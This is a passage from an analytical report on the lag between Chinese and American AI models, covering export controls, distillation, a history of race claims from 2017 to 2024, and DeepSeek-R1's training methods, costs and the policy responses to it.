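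A better test of reliance on American models is what happens when distillation becomes harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai relied significantly on American models.

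She draws the opposite conclusion from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot improved substantially while those safeguards were in place. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and Moonshot could have used answers collected before the safeguards tightened. Neither case establishes how many months of progress come from distillation.

### Copies and experiments

A benchmark tests one copy of a model, but a country that wants AI to write software, run laboratories or search for security flaws also needs enough chips to run many copies. If the United States and China ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. Chinese developers can offset part of this gap with models that need less computing power per answer.

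Computing power also limits research. Labs try new ideas on small models before risking an expensive training run. A lab with seven times the chips can try seven times as many ideas, or test the same number on a much larger scale, where some methods behave differently. This advantage affects which lab finds the next big improvement rather than today's scores, so it matters more for the forward lag than for the lag.

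In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms together had about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This difference in revenue could widen both gaps.

### How unreleased models change the lag

Labs use their models internally before selling them, and some models reach only a few customers. The lag between what two labs actually have is therefore

published lag + months the American lab held its model − months the Chinese lab held its model

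If both labs wait equally long, the published lag is correct. It is too short if the American lab waits longer.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about the same score on Epoch AI's scale, came out on October 23, six months after GPT-5.5 Pro and six and a half months after the limited release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff must have had Mythos Preview before April 7. If they had it two months earlier, the lag would be eight and a half months, minus however long Moonshot had K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

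The right starting date for measuring the gap depends on the purpose. A company choosing a supplier can ignore models it can't buy. A government worried about hacking, or about AI speeding up AI research, should count a model from the day its developer could use it. Restricting access to a model also makes it harder to distill, which could slow developers that are behind.

Chinese developers also hold models back, at least in part. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills than the one it released. There is little public evidence of Chinese labs keeping whole models private for long. Z.ai's unreleased GLM-5.5 is not an example, since its training was still unfinished in November. Chinese labs have much less revenue than their American rivals, so they depend on new releases to attract users and investors. The published lag therefore more likely understates the real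 one than overstates it, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

### The new US rule on rented chips

Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The rule could have a large effect. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a forecast that China's rented computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The increase alone is about twice the computing power of the chips Huawei will make this year.

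*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the matter told reporters that the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access (The Business Times). In that case, its next major model, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

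Longer intervals between releases would raise the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If every release starts five months behind and the lag then grows by a month each month, releases six months apart produce a lag that averages eight months and peaks at 11. With releases a year apart, the lag averages 11 months and peaks at 17.

That calculation assumes China has only one developer. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot all set Chinese records on Epoch AI's index in the first seven months of 2026, so another company could fill a gap left by Moonshot. Having several developers would help less if the rule affected them all at once. Alibaba also seems to have used overseas chips. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia.

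### Forecasts of a longer lag

By late November several commentators expected China to fall further behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described developers losing access to American chips and the outputs of American models at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could be up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, predicted that the American lead would grow from between three and six months to nine months.

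Nine months would not be unusual, since China was further behind than that on Epoch AI's index as recently as late March 2026.

The measurements from mid-2026 point the other way, with shorter lags than before on both Epoch AI's index and UK AISI's hacking tests. But Moonshot and Z.ai trained the models behind those results before the rule existed, and mostly before the autumn's campaign against distillation. The results are good evidence that Chinese labs could keep up under the old restrictions, but the first real test of the new ones will be flagship models trained in 2027.

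Chinese chips partly ease the limits on China's computing power. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

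Chan warned in April that export controls might speed up China's chip industry in the long run, although they slow its AI labs now. Any such benefit looks distant, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's output could also remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory.

Legal imports could change the outlook much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the stockpile's computing power equals roughly two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. The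 chips were awaiting approval from Beijing, which had let in some H200s but not large shipments.

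## Claims of a close race before January 2025

American executives and officials warned that China had nearly caught up in AI, or soon would, years before any index compared the two countries' models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats many of these warnings as lobbying. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned of China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military.

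A speaker with a motive can still be right, so the speakers' evidence is a better test of their claims than their motives. Some said that China was already level with the United States, and others that it was gaining, would overtake the United States or intended to. The same test applies to people who said in those years that China was far behind.

### Eric Schmidt's forecast in 2017

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has spoken about China often enough that his statements can serve as a running record. In November 2017 he summarized China's new national AI plan in a speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said the Chinese government aimed to catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, according to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American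 Security* (2017).

The press attributed the forecast to Schmidt. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presents the plan's date as his own prediction, although the article mentions the plan.

His own forecast, given when an audience member asked about the next five years, was milder. He assumed that the American lead would continue and that China would catch up very quickly, so that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

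Five years later, in November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and no Chinese company had a comparable product. Schmidt's forecast was too early, at least for language models, but the error was mild because he had said "possibly." He had based the forecast on the national plan, the success of Chinese programmers in coding contests, and the many leading Chinese computer scientists who came to watch Google's AlphaGo play Go in Wuzhen. This was evidence of ambition and talent but did not measure what Chinese AI systems could do.

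### Claims that China was already level or ahead

*What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described the idea that China was close to leading the world in AI as "conventional wisdom". The article was about Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University, who disagreed and thought that people were exaggerating China's abilities. A year later, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020) reported that Schmidt had warned that China would lead unless the United States spent billions more on research.

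Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opened its March 2021 final report, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". The *Final Report Executive Summary* added that China could become the world's AI leader within ten years "if current trends do not change". The commission wanted $40 billion for federal AI research, which the letter described as a modest down payment.

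That October, Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, made a stronger claim. He told the Financial Times that the United States would have no chance against China in 15 to 20 years and called the outcome "already a done deal", according to Insurance Journal's *Pentagon Ex-Software Chief Claims China Has Already Won AI Battle* (2021). News outlets reported this as a defeat that had already happened, under headlines such as DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021).

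Chaillan objected to that reading. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021), he wrote, "I never said we lost." He explained that he had meant the United States would have no chance in 15 years if it didn't wake up. He disputed only the claim that the contest was over, and repeated that China was leading in AI and cyber "NOW".

Much of his complaint was about the Pentagon. He had resigned in protest at its slow adoption of new technology and described cyber defenses in some government departments as "kindergarten level", DW reported. A military can be slow to adopt AI while companies in the same country build the best AI in the world, so his experience at the Pentagon was poor evidence about the two countries' AI in general. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) rejected his claim within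 days.

### What the evidence looked like in 2021

Ding later provided the best check on these claims by measuring how long Chinese labs took to match GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he put the delay at one and a half to two years. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the first Chinese equivalents arrived between late 2021 and mid-2022. China therefore had no match for GPT-3 when the commission reported, and probably still had none when Chaillan spoke.

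In summer 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released WuDao 2.0, a model that could easily have made the race look closer than it was. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Forbes presented it as an example of "bigger, stronger, faster AI". Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) explained in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* why the comparison was misleading. WuDao 2.0 combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the parameter count. A larger model also isn't necessarily better, especially if its developer hasn't increased data and computing power to match. WuDao's researchers had also phrased their test questions in a way that made some results look stronger than they were.

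However, language models are not a fair test of everything people said about AI in 2021, when the term usually brought to mind face recognition, drones and recommendation systems as much as chatbots. Schmidt and Work briefly condemned China's use of AI for surveillance, which may be one of the applications in which they thought China led. An index of language models cannot show whether China led in surveillance.

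Research output was another common basis for the claims. *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a report by Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, stressed China's growing strength in AI research and development. Ding argued in China Leadership Monitor that people who judge China by its innovation overrate its challenge to American leadership. A country with many good researchers is more likely to catch up, but research output was weak evidence that China had already done so.

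### "Years, not months"

After ChatGPT's release, claims about the race became easier to test because most concerned the same kind of system. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, called the American position "relatively precarious".

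Toner, Xiao and Ding quoted both men in June 2023 to argue that such fears were overblown. They put China "years, not months" behind in language models. Chinese researchers had told them the lag was at least two or three years.

They also noted that Baidu had launched Ernie Bot, its competitor to ChatGPT, with only prerecorded examples, and that users later found it made mistakes in simple mathematics and translation. They counted 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. They argued that censorship would hold developers back, because developers couldn't reliably keep a model off forbidden subjects without making it less useful.

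This was much better evidence than Chaillan had offered, but the estimate still looked poor in hindsight, partly because "years behind" can mean two things. One is the lag, meaning the age of the American models that the best Chinese models match. If the best Chinese models of mid-2023 were about as good as GPT-3, they were three years behind, because GPT-3 was three years old. Epoch AI has no usable Chinese score from that June, so its index can't be used to check this. The first Chinese model it scored close to the original ChatGPT was Yi-34B, which the startup 01.AI released that November. It scored 117.3, compared with 116.6 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose first version was eleven months old.

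"Years behind" can also describe the forward lag, the time China would need to reach the American level of that day. Most readers probably took it that way, since the article told lawmakers they had time to regulate. The forward lag can now be measured for claims this old. The best American model in June 2023 was GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V2 matched it on Epoch AI's index eleven months later, in May 2024.

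Toner, Xiao and Ding acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Their account of how Chinese labs worked has proved more accurate than their numerical estimate. They compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

In April 2023, Schmidt also opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI development, saying it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). A pause that began then would have ended in October, seven months before a Chinese model matched GPT-4. China could have gained up to six months on the United States, and less if its labs depended on new American research, but it would hardly have taken the lead.

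Estimates of a long lag were still common in spring 2024, and not only among Americans. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, thought Chinese companies were about two years behind. Analytics India Magazine reported that Schmidt told a conference in May that the United States was ahead by "two or three years, probably", which he said was "an eternity" in his world.

DeepSeek released V2 that same month. On Epoch AI's index the lag was then 14 months, its longest since 2023 and still well short of Schmidt's estimate. The forward lag was shorter again. A Chinese model matched the best American model of early May in about four months, or in about eight if Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already held the American record. (Epoch AI gives a single score to the May and September versions of that model, so it isn't clear when Google reached that level.)

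### Forecasts and proposals in 2024

Some of the best-known statements of 2024 assumed an American lead and argued about what would happen to it. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he wrote that China had "a clear path to putting up a very serious fight" and that the situation could change if and when the Chinese Communist Party mobilized for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

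Aschenbrenner's argument didn't require China to be close. He expected that AI might soon speed up AI research so much that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". On that view, even a rival a year behind is dangerous, because a short delay or a theft could erase the lead. Someone who rejects the prospect of such rapid acceleration could accept the same estimate of the lag and see no emergency.

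In July 2024, Sam Altman wrote in The Washington Post that the United States was ahead but couldn't count on staying ahead. It did lead on every index at the time, but events soon supported his warning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September, came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest American models when Altman was writing.

In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the proposal as a sign that a race narrative had taken hold in the United States, but they doubt that China is committed to such a race yet. The recommendation did not estimate how far China trailed the United States. It makes most sense if China is trying to reach AGI first, or might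 try, which benchmarks can't show.

### Schmidt's reversal

Six months after calling the American lead an eternity, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind. Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, noted that he had said the opposite at the same venue in October 2023. He now pointed to China's plentiful electricity, government subsidies and success in getting enough chips "to pull it off".

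The claim that China was ahead may partly come from the reporters' paraphrase, as in 2017. Schmidt was more careful in a Bloomberg interview about his new book, apparently from around the same time. In a clip transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said he had wrongly thought China was two to two and a half years behind. New Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, had convinced him that China had "caught up or they're very close behind".

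Eric Schmidt repeated the point on ABC on December 15, 2024 (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 12-15-24*). Quartz reported that he had believed the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China". According to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*, he thought China had caught up in six months in a remarkable way.

Schmidt was right about the direction of change. The best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index in mid-November was Qwen2.5-72B, at 129.3. That score is within a point of both GPT-4o, released in May, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, so the lag was five or six months, down from 14 in the spring.

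But Schmidt overstated the American lead in May, when he made it about twice as long as the index does, and understated it at the end of the year, when he suggested it had nearly disappeared. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.4 in September, and the full o1 scored 142.3 in December. When Schmidt spoke on ABC, the best Chinese model was 13 points behind. While China was catching up with the models Schmidt had known in the spring, American labs had opened a new gap with reasoning models.

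His comments on hardware have proved least accurate. He told the Harvard audience that Chinese firms had matched American hardware by building powerful chips of their own. Two years later, Huawei was on course to produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

### The claims beside the measurements

Epoch AI built its index after all these people had spoken. Readers can use it to check their claims, but the speakers could not have consulted it. Its scores for older models are also uncertain. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has a confidence interval of about 119 to 130, and DeepSeek-V2's score of 125.5 has one of about 118 to 128. Some Chinese models of the period have no score, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B from February 2024. A Chinese model could have matched GPT-4 a few months before DeepSeek-V2 without appearing in the data, in which case the 14-month estimate of the lag is too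 high.

In the table, "American best" means the American model with the highest score when the person spoke.

| Date | Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence at the time | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt: possibly level in five years | Forecast | China's national plan, coding contests | Too early: GPT-4 unmatched until May 2024 |
| March 2021 | Schmidt and Work: a peer in many areas | Present closeness | Surveillance systems, resources and talent | GPT-3 unmatched; no index for other kinds of AI |
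| March 2021 | NSCAI: could lead within ten years | Conditional forecast | The same | Open until 2031 |
| October 2021 | Chaillan: China leads now | Present leadership | Large but poorly tested Chinese models | GPT-3 probably still unmatched |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: years behind | Large lag | Interviews, weak products, slow match for GPT-3 | American best matched in 11 months |
| Spring 2024 | Tsai: about two years behind | Large lag | Arena ratings, experience at Alibaba | American best matched by the end of 2024 |
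| May 2024 | Schmidt: two or three years behind | Large lag | Arena ratings | Lag of 14 months; American best matched in four to eight |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner: a serious fight if China mobilizes | Conditional forecast | China's talent and industrial capacity | Untested, because it depends on a mobilization |
| July 2024 | Altman: ahead, but not securely | Present lead and forecast | Arena ratings | American best matched by the end of 2024 |
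| November 2024 | Schmidt: the US is falling behind | Present closeness and trend | New Chinese models, Arena ratings | Lag of five or six months |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission: a "Manhattan Project" for AGI | Implied intent | China's goal of leading by 2030 | A lag can't test it |
| December 2024 | Schmidt: China caught up in six months | Trend | The same as in November | Lag of six or seven months |

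The Arena ratings in the table were public throughout, so anyone speaking in 2024 could have checked how voters rated Chinese models. Stanford later calculated that the American lead on Arena shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to under 2% in February 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) used the same figures to argue against racing, on the grounds that a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend a lead that can vanish in 13 months. The Arena figures are a weak measure of ability, but they were still evidence that Chinese models were improving faster than many experts thought.

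### Did the claims come before the evidence?

The charge is largely right about claims up to 2023 that China was level or ahead. Even in that year, Chinese labs had nothing as good as GPT-4. When Chaillan said that China led, it probably had no match for a 17-month-old American language model. Schmidt and Work's claim was easier to defend because they limited it to "many areas" and "some applications", but their letter didn't list those areas, so readers couldn't check it.

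By November 2024 the charge no longer held for claims that China was close, because Schmidt named actual models and the index later put them about half a year behind. It still holds for claims that China led, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

Claims about the trend were the most accurate. Schmidt's remarks in late 2024 followed a year of rising Chinese scores. He had said the opposite in May but changed his mind because of new models.

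The forecasts are harder to fault, because a forecast always comes before the evidence that tests it. A forecast should be judged by whether the speaker had good reasons for it and whether it came true. Schmidt's prediction for 2022 failed. The commission's forecast runs to 2031, and Chaillan's to at least 2036. Both are also hard to prove wrong, because if China never takes the lead, their supporters can say that America heeded the warning.

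DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, embarrassing those who had expected a long wait. R1 came within three points of o1, which was less than seven weeks old. Its lag of a little over four months was far shorter than the two or three years Schmidt had estimated the previous May. The surprise was widespread, and American Affairs later cited R1 as an example of China's AI catching America off guard despite all the warnings since 2017.

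R1 did little to vindicate the earliest warnings, though, because anyone who said in 2021 that China was already ahead was wrong at the time. The skeptics of 2019 and 2021 had described their own time correctly, but later skeptics wrongly assumed that a long lag would stay long, even though Chinese labs had already closed the gap with GPT-3 in under two years.

China had already published its goal of becoming the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030 in July 2017, four months before Schmidt's speech. That supports the claim that China wanted to lead the industry. It's much weaker support for the commission's proposal of November 2024, because wanting the world's strongest AI industry is different from running a crash program to build AGI first.

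## What DeepSeek-R1 showed and how companies and officials responded

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3 on December 26, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. It published the weights of both models and described its methods at length, so outsiders could check much of what it said.

### How R1 learned to reason

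A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, so it can find a mistake and start again. R1 showed users this working as well as the final answer, while OpenAI's reasoning models showed only the answer.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how DeepSeek trained it. They started with the base version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the program rewarded answers that were correct and in the right format. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to

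A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is an answer's reward and A is the strength of the push. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets a push of +1.73. If 12 are correct, each gets only +0.58. The model therefore learns more from a success on a hard problem than from a success on an easy one, and it learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves.

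This training alone raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the output of this model, called R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, about 800,000 further training examples, and a last round of training that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

### What the $5.6 million covered

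The famous cost figure of $5.576 million is for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases it on 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek warned in the report that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries. A later version of the R1 paper put the extra training for R1 at 147,000 hours, or $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's cost.

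The training hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's size and training data. The prediction relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, which outsiders can't verify.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better despite using better chips and 30.84 million GPU hours, 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Meta and DeepSeek trained on similar amounts of text, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can explain most of the difference in GPU hours.

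Many people compared V3's $5.6 million training cost with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this set the cost of one training run against the budgets of whole companies. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, but trained V3 on only 2,048.

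Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was roughly what should have been expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged that V3 trailed the best American models by a gap equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much as they did a year earlier. Both numbers are rough guesses by a competitor. He wrote that the new development was a Chinese company being the first to show the expected saving.

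DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by those models, though they deny adding such answers on purpose. Any developer that trained on web data from 2024 would have had some of the same benefit.

### R1's lag: one month, four months or more

R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, between two OpenAI models. The small o1-mini, at 136.6, came out on September 12, 2024, 130 days before R1. The full o1, at 142.7, came out on December 17, 34 days before R1, though OpenAI had put an earlier version into ChatGPT on December 5. R1 therefore lagged by between one month and a little over four. If the frontier had risen in a straight line between the two OpenAI releases, it would have passed R1's level around October 31, for a lag of 81 days.

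OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini. It scores slightly lower, at 135.8, so using it instead doesn't change the count.

Raschka also gets 130 days, but for a different reason. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a closed model from September 12 was at least as good as R1, while on Epoch AI's index both of OpenAI's models from that day are weaker than R1. The lags match only because the two methods happen to pick the same date.

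The answer also depends on the kind of work. The table shows some of the results DeepSeek published, in per cent.

| Test | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 63.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 53.8 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 41.6 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 60.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
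| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 32.9 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 7.0 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

On the first three tests, R1 had caught up with a model that was five weeks old. On factual questions, it did worse than even GPT-4o, which dated from May 2024 and scored 38.2%, so it trailed by more than eight months. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so differences of a point or less may come from the testing conditions.

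*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found a longer lag using its own set of tests, which included the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. DeepSeek did not close that gap until it released an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Amodei also wrote in his essay that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models "7-10 months older", a figure readers could easily mistake for R1's lag. He was counting from when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counting from that model's release in June 2024 gives about six months. He wrote of R1 only that it essentially replicated o1, with similar results.

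Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, repeated the estimate to a House subcommittee on April 8, saying that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). His footnote cites Amodei's essay, so the two figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### The model OpenAI hadn't released

OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out, but Epoch AI dates o3's release to April 16, 2025. Using the announcement date instead changes the estimate of how far ahead OpenAI was, but not R1's lag, because earlier American models had already reached R1's level.

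The released version of o3 scores 147.1, which is 7.3 points above R1, while o1 scores only 3 points above R1. At 14 points a year, o3's lead equals about six months of progress and o1's equals about two and a half months. If the December version of o3 was nearly as good as the one OpenAI released in April, the public comparison of R1 with o1 in January understated OpenAI's lead by more than half.

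DeepSeek had private models too. The V3 report from December describes using an early R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning, so DeepSeek had at least a version of R1 some weeks before releasing it.

### The last week of January

V3's cost figure had been public since December, but the market fell only after DeepSeek's free app became popular. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store that week, NBC 5 reported, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on Monday, January 27. The usual explanation was that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. Amodei called the fall "baffling", because AI companies put their savings into training better models. Nvidia's growing output since then suggests he was right about demand.

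On January 23, before the crash, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told CNBC that DeepSeek's model was the best or roughly on par with the best American models. His assessment was fair for mathematics and short programming problems but too generous for factual knowledge.

President Trump told House Republicans on January 27 that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also called cheaper AI a good thing because companies could get the same result for less money. Neither remark included an estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026).

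The comparison with Sputnik is poor because the Soviet Union launched its satellite before the United States had launched any, whereas R1 matched a kind of model that OpenAI had been selling for four months. Fist called the comparison "technically misleading" and added that DeepSeek had relied on American chips and research.

Sam Altman of OpenAI posted on January 27 that R1 was impressive, particularly for its price, and promised much better models. Four days later, answering questions on Reddit, he predicted that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years. His prediction was one of the more accurate made that week, since the lag has never returned to its spring 2024 peak.

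### One release, three policies

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to argue for lighter regulation. He posted on January 27 that it showed the AI race would be very competitive, and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had cancelled the order on January 20, the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. Sacks also didn't show that the order had slowed any American model.

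OpenAI (2025) went further in its March 13 submission to the White House, claiming that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for protection from state AI laws and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material. It argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers would ignore copyright anyway. Both arguments would apply just as well if China were three years behind. A small lead makes them sound more urgent, but it doesn't show that state laws or copyright restrictions slow American developers down.

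The claim about the lead was partly right. On Epoch AI's index, the lead of the best released American model was small and had shrunk quickly, from almost 14 points in mid-December to 3 in mid-March. But it had not shrunk since January 20, and OpenAI had not yet released o3. When it did so five weeks later, the gap more than doubled. The same submission described R1 as "at best on par with several US models", which is closer to the measurements than most of what officials said.

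Amodei drew a different lesson on January 29 and argued for tighter export controls. He wrote that DeepSeek's success didn't prove the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop China from getting tens of thousands of chips. Some of DeepSeek's chips were models that Nvidia could still legally sell to China, and DeepSeek had probably bought others before the United States banned them. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

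On the same day, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued nearly the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

V3 gives that argument some support. The H800's main handicap was slower connections between chips, and DeepSeek worked hard to hide the delays when chips exchange data. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. Scarcity can also make a company more efficient and still leave it worse off, since it could have used the same methods on more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were. His complaint is better evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek than V3's quality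 is evidence that they helped.

The third lesson drawn from R1 was to spend more. Altman ended his January post by arguing that computing power mattered more than ever. Less than a week earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centers. In its March submission, OpenAI asked for help with infrastructure, including a modernized power grid. Fist wanted federal money for prizes, secure chips and research into how AI models work. He also asked for a government team that could assess foreign models quickly, because Washington had at first relied on DeepSeek's own account of R1.

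That last proposal follows most directly from what happened. DeepSeek had published its research, and its use of American chips was no secret, yet officials were surprised. The other proposals may or may not be good policy, but most of their advocates had wanted them before R1. Amodei mentions in his first sentence that he had argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

### The year after R1

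Amodei also wrote in his essay that training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore build a good reasoning model if they started with a strong base model. He predicted that this close competition would end quickly as the leaders spent far more. R1's extra training cost of $294,000, which DeepSeek had not yet published when he wrote, fits his account well.

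The table shows the gap on Epoch AI's index over the next year, using scores from September 2026. The lags use the same one-point rule as the earlier table for 2026, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

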